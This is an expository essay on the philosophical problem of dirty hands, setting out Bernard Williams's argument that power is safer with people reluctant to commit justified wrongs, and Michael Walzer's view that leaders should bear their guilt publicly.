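# The reluctance criterion for trusting people who wield dangerous power

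## What dirty hands are, and three kinds of reluctance

The reluctance criterion holds that dangerous power should go only to people who find its morally disagreeable uses hard. The rule derives from *Politics and Moral Character* (1978) by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, though he never gave it that name. He thought that a politician who does ugly things easily when they are necessary will probably also do them when they are not. He was writing about politicians, as are most philosophers who have taken up the subject, but the same difficulty arises in any position whose holder may have to lie to people, use them or hurt them to do the job well.

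Philosophers call that difficulty the problem of dirty hands. A person has dirty hands when he does a real moral wrong for reasons that justify it or even require it. A minister who takes a bribe is corrupt but doesn't have dirty hands in this sense, because nothing justifies what he did. Nor does a minister who raises an unpopular tax for good reasons, because on most views he has wronged nobody. The phrase comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which the Communist leader Hoerderer says that his own hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the phrase is widely used today largely because of the American political theorist Michael Walzer. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) answers no to Hoerderer's question and explains why with two cases that philosophers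 still argue about.

### Walzer's two cases

In Walzer's example, a man of known principle is running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest local party boss that involves handing out contracts for school construction over the next four years. He puts off his aides when they remind him of the offer and refuses to work out what it would do for the campaign. Walzer finds his hesitation uninteresting if he simply feels unclean at the thought of this particular boss, but interesting if he has reasons for it. Some supporters may back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may suspect that his ambition makes the bargain tempting, fear that deals made now will undermine the goals he is running to achieve, or just think the deal dishonest. Walzer still hopes he will make it if the election matters enough.

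In the other, harsher case, a politician wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace and decolonisation, which he sincerely wants. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way. The authorities have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. The politician believes that torture is always abominable, and said so often and angrily while campaigning. But he orders the prisoner's torture because he is convinced he must do it to save the people the bombs would kill.

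On Walzer's account, this man does what he ought to do and does wrong in doing it. Some philosophers think this is a contradiction. Kai Nielsen, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, called the category of dirty hands a conceptual confusion. He held that a leader facing two evils should choose the lesser, and that if the leader then feels guilty, the feeling does not make him guilty. Fabian Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, removes the contradiction by suggesting that a duty can be real and still give way when enough is at stake on the other side. Torturing someone can then be right overall and still break a duty owed to that person. Some defenders of dirty hands think this makes the wrong too slight, since the leader has done the right thing, and they want a wrong serious enough to deserve remorse.

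Philosophers also disagree about how bad the wrong has to be. Walzer later came to allow dirty hands only in a "supreme emergency", when a whole community faces destruction, as Britain seemed to in 1940 and 1941 when it decided to bomb the centres of German cities. This would rule out his own example of the candidate and the ward boss. Williams wrote mostly about lesser wrongs, such as misleading statements, broken promises and temporary alliances with distasteful people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that much of what writers count as dirty hands is regrettable without being immoral, such as giving a ministry to a coalition partner ahead of a better-qualified colleague. The objection is partly fair, but everyday cases are more useful for a rule about choosing people, because few candidates for power have ever given an order that a nation's survival depended on, while nearly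 all of them have had occasion to mislead someone.

### What a justification leaves behind

Suppose someone misses a meeting he promised a friend because he stopped to pull a drowning child out of a river. He owes the friend an explanation, but once the friend has heard it, the friend has no fair complaint. The emergency overrides the promise, and Williams thinks it would be utterly unreasonable for the rescuer even to feel uneasy. In less clear cases of this type, the person may reasonably feel uneasy, but only because he doubts whether he chose correctly.

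Suppose a minister assures a town that its hospital is safe, knowing that it is not, because an outcry would sink a health reform that will save many more people. He may have no doubt that he chose correctly, and the townspeople may even agree once they hear the whole story. He still lied to them, and it would be foolish to tell them that they have no right to complain. Williams uses the term "moral remainder" for the part of a wrong that a good justification does not cancel, and about which the victim can still justly complain. Fellow politicians may have less to complain of than the town does, since they know that politics is rough, though Williams doubts that this excuses everything done even to them. He was already worried about politicians who could not see the complaint and sincerely thought that their victims had misunderstood the situation.

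The idea of a moral cost underlies the remainder. A moral cost is the loss involved in wronging someone, as distinct from a loss of welfare or money. If the minister openly closes one hospital to build a better one elsewhere, he trades one benefit for another, whereas if he lies to the town, he trades people's right to an honest answer for a benefit. Williams holds that the lie carries the larger moral cost, because part of the point of a right is that good consequences alone should not override it.

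Politics produces such costs often, and part of the reason is arithmetical. People who reason from consequences multiply the size of a possible gain by its probability. Where thousands of lives are at stake, a very small probability will do: a one per cent chance of saving ten thousand people comes out at a hundred lives, which looks like ample reason to wrong a handful. Ninety-nine times in a hundred the handful will have suffered for nothing. (The figures are only an illustration. Williams makes the point without any, remarking that victims may find that the violation of their rights served only "an outside chance".)

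Wendt describes the moral remainder in practical terms, as a duty to make up for what one did. A man who breaks into a stranger's car because he has no other way of getting to a hospital may be acting rightly, but he still owes the owner some compensation. Wendt doubts that this is severe enough to count as dirty hands. The moral remainder is therefore a broader category than dirty hands, since many small, justified trespasses leave one. Discomfort is broader still. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a parent can hate withdrawing a child's privileges without wronging the child. Feeling bad about an act does not by itself show that the act wronged anyone.

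### Three things that people call reluctance

When people praise a leader as reluctant, they may mean that he never wanted power, that he finds certain acts hard to do, or that he feels bad about what he has done. People easily shift from one of these meanings to another.

Of the three kinds of reluctance, unwillingness to hold power is the oldest in philosophy. In Plato's *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates says that the city whose rulers are most reluctant to govern is always the best governed, and the city whose rulers are most eager is the worst. Plato's ideal rulers are philosophers who know a better life than politics and take their turn in office "as a stern necessity". His main reason for wanting reluctant rulers is that people who love ruling will have rivals who love it too, and they will fight. Earlier in the dialogue, he says that money and honours don't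 tempt good people to rule. They do it to avoid the penalty for refusing, the worst part of which is that somebody worse may rule them. He supposes that in a city made up entirely of good people, citizens would compete to stay out of office as keenly as they now compete for it.

Plato's argument is not about what a ruler is willing to do once he is in office. Under that argument, the philosopher might dislike a day of honest road-building as much as a day of deceit, since both keep him from philosophy.

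Someone is reluctant in Williams's sense if he finds it hard to lie to the town or to order the torture, whatever he feels about holding office. Pausing before answering is not enough. Williams asks for "genuine disquiet when one arrives at" the answer, and he thinks this disquiet is correct even when the answer is too, because it responds to a wrong that the decision has not removed. The reluctance criterion therefore requires a settled disposition to find such acts hard and to remain disquieted after deciding to do them. The disquiet must be about the wrong, rather than the kind of fastidiousness that would make a candidate avoid a ward boss he finds repellent.

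Feeling bad afterwards is different again, because a person can feel bad without believing he did wrong. Walzer's example is a firing squad. Officers sometimes load some of the rifles with blanks and do not tell the men which, so that no man knows whether he fired a lethal shot. Walzer asks the reader to grant that the execution is justified and that the men think so. They feel guilty anyway, because the inhibition against killing is so strong, and the blanks relieve them. Walzer is glad of this, since the men are innocent and suffering. But a man who believed the prisoner innocent, and took part for some overriding reason, could not honestly take comfort in the blanks, because they would not change what he believed about the act.

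A person can have any one of these without the others. Walzer's candidate wants office enough to run for it but is still reluctant to make the deal. An official may sign a cruel order in a minute and lie awake over it for a month. His suffering is real, but it comes too late to help the people he hurt. A careful driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel dreadful, though he had no choice to hesitate over. Other people stop feeling reluctant once they have acted. The Renaissance writer Niccolò Machiavelli taught that a good man who wants to rule must learn how not to be good. Walzer guesses that the hero of that teaching is reluctant at first but then basks in his glory, so he would lack the lasting disquiet that Williams also asked for.

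The three kinds of reluctance also affect conduct at different times. Unwillingness to hold power affects who seeks office and how readily they give it up. Difficulty with an act arises while the person is deciding whether to do it. Feeling bad afterwards can influence a decision only if the person expects the feeling beforehand or remembers it the next time.

### The disposition and its display

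A disposition is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways, and nobody can observe one directly in someone else. The public sees only a display, meaning words or behaviour that express discomfort, whether or not the person feels it. For example, a leader who sleeps well can still claim to have sleepless nights. Walzer describes the "suffering servant", who sends other men to their deaths with a heavy heart and tells everyone that they cannot know how much he suffers. Walzer suspects such people of masochism, hypocrisy or both, but admits that this suspicion is often mistaken.

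Real discomfort can also go unseen. Wendt observes that democratic politicians often hide their dirty hands in "clean gloves" because they need to look legitimate. The minister who lied about the hospital may be deeply troubled, but he can hardly show it while the lie still has to work. Williams wanted politicians to be disposed to reluctance, but he had no wish to watch them suffer and thought public penance unsuitable for them.

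He also saw that wanting rulers to have it did not settle how to get such people into office. He combined Plato's question, how the good can rule, with Machiavelli's, how to rule the world as it is, and found the result discouraging, because people as pure as Plato's could do little in a world as rough as Machiavelli's. He therefore asked for less purity, so long as rulers keep an active sense of moral costs and limits. If some people must hold power to do terrible things, the rest of us have to judge from outside whether they have kept that sense, and what their discomfort tells us about it.

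Williams thinks leaders' reluctance matters for what they will do next, because people who find such acts hard are more likely to stop when the acts are unnecessary. Walzer looks at what leaders have already done, and argues that one who acknowledges his guilt and bears it publicly gives evidence that he is a moral person who knows he did wrong. Others, including utilitarians, reply that a good leader need not suffer at all. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, so they see no guilt in a correct choice. The political theorist Edward Hall takes a more suspicious view in *Seductions of Power* (2026). He argues that citizens should doubt most claims that a terrible act is necessary and trust in scrutiny and limits on power, whatever the leader feels.

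## Williams's argument that reluctant people are more likely to stop

Williams opens *Politics and Moral Character* by asking what sorts of person we want and need as politicians, which he treats as separate from the question of which acts are right. Even if philosophers had worked out the correct answer to every moral problem a minister could face, he thinks it would not be enough to choose ministers who can give those answers. Some correct answers call for very disagreeable acts, and he worries about people who find those answers too easy to give. If two ministers tell the same justified lie and only one finds it difficult, they have acted equally well by any theory of right action, but we may still have good reason to want only the reluctant one in office.

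Williams assumes that it makes some difference what individual politicians are like. He says that anyone who flatly denies this probably thinks morality has nothing to do with politics, and that for such a person there is no subject to discuss.

### The squalid end of politics

Williams complains that academics who write about power like epic examples, such as dealings between hostile states or ruthless policies that history may or may not justify. He begins at the "simply squalid end of the subject", with the politician as a working professional. Such a person may lie, break promises, argue a case he knows to be one-sided, sacrifice the interests of worthy people to those of unworthy ones and, if his position is strong enough, bully and blackmail. The same conduct occurs wherever people bargain over large interests with few fixed rules, as they do in much of business. People condemn it more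 in politics because politicians profess higher aims than businessmen do, and because voters in a democracy control politicians partly through what they expect of them.

In the simplest cases, a worthy project will fail without the disagreeable act. The minister who lied to a town about its hospital did so because the truth would have sunk a reform that would save many more people. Williams thinks that other cases are more common and "more insidious". In these, the act seems necessary only to keep going, to head off opposition, or to stop a project from becoming impossible later. The same minister might mislead a journalist the following month to protect his own reputation, reasoning that the reform needs a minister with a good one. He might then break a promise to a colleague to help his party win an election, reasoning that only his party will keep the reform. Each act has a justification,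 but each is less directly connected to the moral aim than the last. Williams thinks this process ends with a politician whose one remaining moral consideration is that his party's objectives are, taken as a whole, worthwhile, which is so remote from his particular acts that none of them can trouble him.

The minister has moved from a case in which a worthy end really requires the disagreeable act towards unnecessary cases, in which it only seems to or somebody says it does. He may not have noticed the change. Even the wish to stay in office, which Williams accepts as a proper part of politics, gradually becomes plain ambition at a point nobody can identify.

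A politician could escape the danger by refusing ever to do such things, but Williams thinks he would then very probably have to give up seriously pursuing "even the moral ends of politics". The minister, for example, would lose the reform if he stayed honest. Williams allows that somebody in a modest administrative post may never face the choice, that other people are lucky, and that a few seem to have "a virtue or a moral cunning" that drives such situations away. But a politician who shares the highest responsibilities is virtually certain to face the choice.

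He therefore looks for people who still notice when a decision involves a moral loss, unlike cynics, but who also see, unlike innocents, that politics can exist only if some moral considerations sometimes give way to it. Williams later calls the innocents' condition "political idiocy". The Spectator's review of the volume containing the essay (1980) singled out that phrase as his verdict on people who apply private morality wholesale to public life.

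### The claim about reluctance

Williams says we need some politicians to fill the space between cynicism and idiocy, people who believe that an act can remain morally disagreeable after they have justified it politically. He calls it basic to his argument that only people who are reluctant to do the disagreeable thing when it is necessary "have much chance of not doing it when it is not necessary".

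Williams says he does not find reluctant politicians edifying to look at. "Sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians," he writes, "least of all successful ones," referring to the rough cloth that penitents wore to show others they were sorry. A politician who is as ruthless as his colleagues but unhappier about it has not spared anyone harm. Williams values reluctance because it prevents some acts, which the public seldom hears about.

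A companion essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), helps to explain Williams's dislike of display. In it he distinguishes caring about other people from caring about oneself as a caring person. A man may act out of great love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan, her lover in the medieval legend. Williams calls the second kind of motive self-indulgent when the man thinks too much about expressing his own disposition, and enjoys the thought, instead of thinking about what the situation needs.

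He set political cases aside in that essay, but the distinction applies easily to them. A minister who is reluctant on the town's behalf thinks about what the lie will do to the town, while one who is reluctant on his own behalf thinks about what it will do to his picture of himself. Only the first kind of reluctance gives the town much protection, because the second minister may drop his objection as soon as an aide finds wording that is misleading but literally true, even though the town is no better off.

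### Judgement, and what a group can hear

Williams gives two reasons for his claim, and he regards the one about judgement as the main one. He argues that politicians cannot have the simpler disposition to do disagreeable things exactly when they are necessary, because "there is no disposition which just consists in getting it right every time", in politics or in anything else. People get things right through other traits, such as attention, experience and habits of feeling. A doctor, for example, cannot simply resolve to prescribe strong painkillers to exactly those patients who need them, but being wary of prescribing them makes her check her decision.

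A politician who asks whether a lie is necessary has to weigh an immediate moral objection against some large and distant aim. No procedure will do this for him. How serious the objection seems to him depends on how he is used to feeling about lies, and if he feels nothing, he will tend to give it no weight.

Williams does not spell out why we should look for reluctance when a lie is necessary and reluctance appears to do no good, but an answer is available to him. While the minister is still deciding, he does not know whether the reform really depends on the lie. He does know that he would be lying, and to whom. A feeling that comes early enough to make him check has to be a response to these facts, and since they are the same whether or not the lie is necessary, the feeling will come in both cases. Someone who feels nothing about a necessary lie would therefore also lack the feeling that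 could make him check before telling an unnecessary one.

Politicians seldom decide alone, so Williams extends the argument to groups. When several people discuss what to do, the outcome depends on their shared dispositions and on what they expect of one another. These affect which considerations the group will take seriously and which hesitations a member can usefully mention. When the minister and his advisers meet to discuss the hospital, for example, a junior adviser who asks whether they have to lie will sound naive if everyone there finds lying easy, and next time he will keep quiet. If several of them find it hard, the question is an ordinary one and somebody has to answer it. Williams recalls a politician who used to dismiss points as "not a serious political argument", by which he meant, more or less, that they raised something other than politics, particularly something moral. Williams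 thought the man was partly bluffing, but a bluff like this can silence people as effectively as a sincere dismissal.

Williams calls the habit of reluctance an essential obstacle to "the happy acceptance of the intolerable". In the most settled groups, some options never come up. Williams observes that in ordinary politics there is "no question" of having one's opponents killed, and politicians would think a colleague outrageous or insane for mentioning it. Reluctance this deep works before anyone has to exercise judgement, but a group can lose it gradually as its members get used to hearing such things proposed.

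This part of the argument also implies a limit to what one good appointment can achieve. If a reluctant minister's colleagues find everything easy, he may have nobody with whom he can usefully raise a doubt. But an easy-going minister with reluctant colleagues will hear objections he would never have thought of himself.

### Reluctance as the correct response

Williams expects fewer people to accept his other reason. He holds that reluctance is the correct reaction even when the act is necessary, as well as a useful habit, because the act still involves a real moral loss. A minister who is uneasy about his lie to the town understands his situation better than one who is not.

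Many moral philosophers would deny that any such cost remains. Queloz (2024), in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics*, traces the denial, as Williams understood it, to two principles that look harmless. The first is that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The second is that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Suppose the minister ought to tell the town the truth and ought to save the reform, but cannot do both. The first principle implies that he is obliged to do both, and the second implies that he is not. One of the two obligations must therefore have been merely apparent. If he acts on the real one, he has broken no obligation, and the townspeople may be disappointed but have no moral complaint.

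The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the principles. Williams thought that the conclusion misrepresented moral experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) illustrates his view with a ship's officer who has to beat drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat with an oar. He saves as many people as anyone could have, but the memory torments him afterwards. A philosopher who thinks that a correct choice leaves no reason for regret would have to tell him not to give it a second thought, which is surely wrong. According to the encyclopedia, what he did is enough to justify his anguish, whether or not the anguish makes him a better officer in future.

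Williams needs this point because the habit would otherwise be fragile. Suppose that a minister values his reluctance only as a useful reflex, and believes that it responds to nothing real when an act is necessary. Whenever he is convinced that a lie is necessary, he will have a good reason to ignore the reflex. But he will be just as convinced in many cases where the lie is unnecessary, so he will ignore his reluctance when he most needs it. A minister who believes that every such lie wrongs somebody has no such reason. The encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty about blame: people who came to think of blame as a fiction with a useful social function could not sincerely go on blaming one another.

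The belief in a moral cost also explains why Williams wants the disquiet to last beyond the decision. If the minister stopped feeling uneasy once he judged the lie to be necessary, his discomfort would give him a motive to reach that judgement quickly. If the disquiet stays with him either way, calling the lie necessary brings no relief. Queloz thinks people are drawn to the view that a right decision wrongs nobody partly because it frees them from unease about those who lost by it. He thinks we should want people in hard professions to keep that unease, since it prompts them to ask whether a questionable act is really necessary.

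Utilitarians can agree that the habit is useful, and can even treat distaste for such acts as a "reassuring sign of good character". Williams objects that they cannot say what the distaste responds to when the act is correct.

### From the claim to the criterion

Williams's claim that only reluctant people have much chance of stopping does not imply that they will stop. An official may hate every cruel order he signs and still sign them all, because he is afraid of his superiors or regards his feelings as a weakness. Reluctance is close to necessary for restraint but far from sufficient. Voters who accepted the claim could use it to rule out candidates who lack reluctance, but they would need other grounds for trusting the rest.

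Williams also claims only that reluctant people are more likely to stop. A person who finds cruelty easy may still hold back because he fears prison or because a colleague refuses to cooperate. Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, doubts that disquiet is even nearly necessary, since he thinks some good politicians acknowledge moral costs calmly. How much difference reluctance makes in practice is a factual question, and Williams offers no studies or histories to answer it. He relies on a plausible account of how people judge.

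The reluctance criterion goes further than Williams's claim, because it tells us to give dangerous power only to reluctant people. It therefore needs several more premises. Unnecessary cases must come up often enough to matter, and the person in power must be unable to tell them reliably from necessary ones. The wrongs that reluctance prevents must outweigh the loss when a reluctant person refuses something necessary. Reluctance must survive years in office. Those choosing must be able to recognise it in a candidate, and enough reluctant candidates must also be competent. Finally, outside checks must be unable to restrain an easy-going person equally well. Williams saw some of this, and went on to ask which features of a political system would favour the people he wanted.

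Williams argues that the character of politicians matters more than that of some other professionals who do unpleasant things, such as lawyers. He sets out an argument about lawyers that he finds tempting. It would be bad if people could not enforce their legal rights, and they need lawyers to do so. Enforcing some of those rights involves disagreeable acts, such as harassing a witness, and any lawyer who is really effective at this must be "fairly horrible". So it is good that some lawyers are fairly horrible. Williams mentions several ways of resisting this argument, but he thinks the public could live with its conclusion if it were true. A lawyer's work has limits, and his own clients have no reason to regret the ways in which he is horrible. A politician's work has much vaguer limits. A lawyer also typically conceals things from the other side, but a politician's reasons for concealment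 are always reasons for concealing things from the electorate, whom he is supposed to serve. The public would therefore have cause for alarm if a similar argument showed that effective politicians must be fairly horrible.

### What reluctance costs

Invented figures make it easier to examine the premise that the wrongs prevented outweigh the losses. Aides bring an official 100 proposals for disagreeable acts, 10 of which are necessary. An easy-going official approves all 10 necessary acts and 30 of the other 90. A reluctant official looks harder at each proposal and approves 9 of the necessary acts and 5 of the others. A third official has no better judgement than the easy-going one, but randomly rejects half of what the easy-going one would approve.

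| Official | Necessary acts approved (of 10) | Unnecessary acts approved (of 90) | Unnecessary share of approved acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Reluctant | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Refuses at random | 5 | 15 | 75% |

Three-quarters of the acts the easy-going official approves are unnecessary, compared with just over a third of those the reluctant official approves. The reluctant official misses one necessary act but avoids 25 unnecessary wrongs, so we should prefer him unless missing that act is worse than committing those 25 wrongs. These figures assume that the easy-going official rejects two-thirds of the unnecessary proposals, which is more generous than Williams's view that such a person had little chance of stopping.

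The official who refuses at random shows that refusing more often is not enough. He avoids 15 unnecessary wrongs but misses five necessary acts, which is three wrongs avoided for each miss, and the proportion of necessary acts among those he approves is no higher than before. Most of the benefit of reluctance disappears if it only makes a person slower to act, without making him better at telling necessary acts from unnecessary ones. The criterion therefore has little value unless the argument about judgement is right.

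The result also depends on how common necessary cases are. If each official's approval rates stay the same but half of the proposals are necessary, the reluctant official avoids about 14 unnecessary wrongs and misses five necessary acts. He is then the better choice only if missing a necessary act is no worse than about three unnecessary wrongs. If one proposal in a hundred is necessary, that limit rises to 275. Hall thinks that politicians often invoke necessity falsely, and if he is right, real choices are closer to the one-in-a-hundred case.

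The reluctant official can do more harm overall when missing a single necessary act might allow a catastrophe. Suppose that one of the original 10 necessary acts would prevent a disaster as bad as a thousand unnecessary wrongs. If his one miss is equally likely to be any of the 10, he has a one in ten chance of letting the disaster happen, which is an expected loss of about 100 wrongs, compared with the 25 he avoids. On these figures we should prefer the easy-going official, and anyone who thinks that a particular power exists mainly to prevent disasters has a serious reason to doubt the criterion.

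However, misses may not be random. In the cases Williams has in mind, it is usually clear what the reluctant politician should do, and he is uneasy because he knows the harm it will do, not because he is indecisive. He is therefore more likely to miss a marginal case than an obvious one. This is only partly reassuring, because a disaster may look like a marginal case until it happens.

Unnecessary acts can also be disastrous, as when a leader orders a strike in response to a false alarm. Suppose one of the 90 unnecessary proposals would cause a disaster as large as the one the necessary act would prevent. If approvals are spread evenly, the easy-going official has a one in three chance of approving it, and the reluctant official one in eighteen. Choosing the reluctant official lowers the chance of causing a disaster by about 28 percentage points and raises the chance of failing to prevent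 one by 10, so he is again the better choice.

People who want an official's approval can also learn to describe the stakes as so enormous that even a tiny chance of success seems to justify the act. They will do this often if the official becomes less reluctant whenever they warn of catastrophe. The case for reluctant holders still holds despite the problem of catastrophe when misusing a power can do as much harm as not using it, but the case is weak when the power can prevent great harm and cause little. Either way, we don't want somebody who cannot act at all. The best we can hope for is people who are, in Queloz's phrase, "as scrupulous as they can be" while remaining as ruthless as the job requires.

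### Ordering violence

Williams ends the essay with acts that would ordinarily be crimes, such as murder and torture. He lists four propositions, and if all of them were true there would be little hope of finding honourable people for high office, except in minor roles and favourable circumstances. In outline they are:

1. The state is justified in some violence that no private citizen would be justified in.
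2. If the state is justified in doing something, some official is justified in ordering it.
3. Nobody is justified in ordering what he would not be prepared to do himself.
4. Official violence is so like private violence that being prepared to do it amounts to a criminal tendency.

Together, these claims imply that a state that needs violence needs someone to order it, that this person must be prepared to carry it out himself, and that anyone so prepared has a criminal tendency. If so, the only people who could rightly give the order are people nobody should want in office.

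Williams thinks that only anarchists will deny that the state is justified in using some violence that private citizens are not justified in using, and he calls it a platitude that some official may then order it. He is less sure that official violence is so similar to private violence. He distinguishes structured violence, such as lawful executions and the use of force by police, from unstructured violence, such as irregular operations abroad in the national interest. A police officer who is prepared to make an arrest by force need not have a criminal tendency, so the similarity does not hold in general. But Williams finds it quite plausible that it holds for some unstructured acts, and that some of those acts are still justified. For those acts, the bleak conclusion still follows if one may order only what one would do oneself.

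Williams thinks it is false that people should order only what they would be prepared to do themselves. People often assume something similar in other arguments, such as when they say that nobody should eat meat unless they would be prepared to work in an abattoir. Williams thinks such arguments need further support or should be abandoned. In the case of politicians, he objects that leaders who were prepared to do the deed themselves "might be far too willing to order it".

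The demand still has some use. A leader who signs an order will usually never see the person it harms, and asking himself whether he could do the deed with his own hands is a good way to find out what he is ordering. But as a test of who should have power, it favours the wrong people, because those with the weakest inhibitions pass most easily. Walzer's politician, for example, has to decide whether to have a prisoner tortured. A man who could do the torturing himself without much trouble would pass the test, but if somebody must have the authority to give such an order, Williams's argument favours a man who could not bear to do it.

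Williams's argument requires leaders to be reluctant to order the act, and a leader who couldn't carry it out may still be willing to order it. Someone who would faint at the sight of an interrogation may sign the papers without a qualm because somebody else will be in the room. Similarly, many people who could never work in an abattoir buy meat every week and think nothing of it.

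## Walzer's view that guilt should be shown to the public

Walzer wanted citizens to be able to tell whether a leader who orders torture cares about what he is doing, and thought they could tell by looking at how he deals with his guilt. They cannot tell from the order alone, because a leader who cares and one who does not can order the torture of the same prisoner on the same evidence. This would not have troubled Williams much. Writing five years after Walzer, he valued reluctance for the acts it prevents, and it can prevent them without anybody noticing.

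Walzer gives the example of a candidate who has to make a corrupt deal with a ward boss to win an important election. The candidate's supporters hope he will overcome his scruples, but they want him, rather than just anyone, to make the deal "precisely because he has scruples about it". Walzer adds that we know the candidate is doing right because he knows he is doing wrong.

Taken literally, that last remark cannot be correct. A scrupulous candidate might misjudge the race, make the deal when he would have won without it, and feel just as guilty. His supporters can learn something about him from his guilt, but not whether the deal was necessary. They know that in Walzer's example only because Walzer stipulates it. A more defensible version is that if somebody must be free to make such deals, it should be a man who would not make one lightly.

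### Guilt as evidence

The case for visible guilt is clearest in the torture example. Before the leader gave the order, his supporters took his angry speeches against torture as a sign of his goodness. Afterwards the speeches are much weaker evidence, since a man who never meant them might have given the same order. Walzer says the leader's willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt, and perhaps to do penance for it, is now "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is good enough for politics without being too good for it. A man who was only moral would have refused to give the order, while one who was only a politician would have given it and pretended that his hands were clean.

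Citizens need this evidence because they have to decide whether to leave him in office, where he will face similar decisions. If he says he did nothing wrong, they may reasonably wonder what else he now thinks is permissible. Admitting the wrong gives them some reason to believe that the rule against torture still matters to him and that he would need a very strong reason to break it again.

"Only" is probably too strong. Citizens could also look at whether he compensates the prisoner, refuses to allow torture in less urgent cases, or lets a court examine his order. But Walzer could count all of these as ways of bearing guilt, which takes more than saying one feels guilty.

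What the leader says also matters. Walzer borrows a distinction between justifications and excuses from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A justification typically denies that one was at fault, while an excuse typically admits it. Hamlet, who has been harsh to his mother, says that he must be cruel only to be kind. He justifies his cruelty by the kindness he expects to come of it, but he also admits that he is being cruel and pleads that he has no choice. A minister who lied to a town about its hospital might offer only a justification, saying that the lie saved a valuable reform. To satisfy Walzer, he would also have to say that he had wronged the people he lied to.

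### Believing oneself guilty

Walzer thinks the leader must do more than feel terrible. He contrasts the leader with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who understands that his war is just but that killing is still terrible. Augustine thought a good man would be sad about such killing, but he did not think it was wrong. Walzer's leader believes that torture is always wrong, so by his own standards he has committed a moral crime, and sadness is too weak a response.

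The firing squad shows how believing one is guilty differs from feeling guilty. The blanks in some of the rifles relieve men who feel guilty about an execution they think is justified, and Walzer thinks other people, even moral philosophers, should help such men escape the feeling. But if the blanks comfort a man who believes the prisoner is innocent, Walzer says, we can be reasonably certain that his belief "is not morally serious". The blanks make it less likely that his bullet killed the prisoner, but he still agreed to help kill someone he thought innocent.

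The same test applies well beyond firing squads, wherever a person might take comfort in something that makes him feel less responsible without changing what he did. Large organisations offer many such comforts. A minister can have one office draft a cruel order, another review it and a third sign it, so that nobody feels that he gave it. If this arrangement consoles the minister, feeling responsible probably troubled him more than the wrong itself. However, outsiders who can see the arrangement usually cannot tell whether it consoles him.

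Walzer also separates guilt from worry about the outcome. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty suggested that a leader's anguish comes from not knowing whether his awful act will achieve anything, and that he may stop feeling guilty if it does. Walzer replies that success may relieve the leader but does not make him innocent. His victims might absolve him when they see the result, but history cannot. Walzer writes that "the anxiety of the gambler is of no great moral interest." If a leader's distress ends as soon as the police find the bombs, he was worried about the outcome, not guilty about what he had done.

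### Glory, anguish and penance

Walzer finds three traditions of thought about how a person should live with dirty hands, and he traces them loosely to classical, Protestant and Catholic ideas. He thinks each is partly right but doubts that he can combine them into a single view.

Machiavelli represents the classical tradition. His founders of states do terrible things. Romulus murders his brother, and Numa lies to the people. Machiavelli writes that "when the act accuses, the result excuses". On Walzer's reading, the cruelty stays bad, but people forget it when they praise the founder's success. Many readers instead take the line to mean that good results make cruelty right, but Walzer argues that nobody would then need to learn how *not* to be good. Someone who does bad things badly gets no credit for good intentions. Machiavelli never tells us what the successful founder thinks of himself.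 Walzer remarks that such a man is "unlikely to keep a diary", though modern readers "want a record of his anguish". Walzer thinks this silence is the main reason readers have doubted Machiavelli's moral sensitivity.

In his essay *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber describes an anguished politician who wants to do good in the world and also to save his soul, but finds that he cannot do both because politics relies on violence. He chooses politics fully aware of what he is giving up, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer admires this self-awareness and wants politicians to have a similar inner life.

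Walzer objects to relying on the leader's suffering alone. Weber's hero is the suffering servant, and the public cannot know how much his duty makes him suffer, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". Nobody else can check whether he suffered enough, or at all. Even if his suffering is sincere, Walzer points out, only his own capacity for suffering limits his crimes, when the limit ought to be how much the rest of us can suffer. A leader who can endure a great deal of anguish could go on giving terrible orders for years and believe that his anguish makes up for them.

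Walzer wants the leader's suffering to be socially expressed, at least sometimes, because like punishment it "confirms and reinforces our sense that certain acts are wrong". He also wants society to limit that suffering, because he thinks it best for everyone if a politician with dirty hands has some hope of personal salvation, however the politician understands it. Walzer says little about why, but one plausible reason is that someone who thinks he is already damned has less to lose by committing another crime.

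The Catholic tradition gives guilt both an expression and a limit. A leader commits a specific crime, pays a specific penalty and then has clean hands again, or as clean as human hands can be. Walzer mentions a similar, earlier idea from Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, who suggested that soldiers who had killed in war might stay away from communion for three years. His main example is Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about terrorists in tsarist Russia who kill for their cause and are prepared to die for having killed. They go to the scaffold happy because they believe that their deaths complete what they did and end their guilt.

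Walzer finds this extreme, but he thinks it exaggerates a sensible doctrine. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. The state punishes people who break its laws, but hardly anyone punishes a leader who breaks moral rules for reasons of state. Walzer says dirty hands would be no problem if somebody did, because we would honour the leader for the good he had done and punish him for the bad. He cannot name any authority to impose the penalty, though, except a priest in the confessional.

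Walzer still finds this tradition the most attractive of the three, because it makes people at least imagine a penalty that fits the crime, and so think about how bad the crime was. Politicians are never certain that they have found the best way to reach their goals, so they commit crimes that they "only think ought to be committed". Walzer does not want them to do this too quickly or too often, a concern close to Williams's about unnecessary acts.

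Tillyris objects that requiring penance makes the conflict between politics and morality seem like a passing episode that ends in harmony, although dirty hands are a regular part of political life. A minister who does penance for one lie may have to tell another a month later. A leader who cared nothing about the wrong could also regard a fixed penance as a fee, just as some motorists regard parking fines as the cost of parking.

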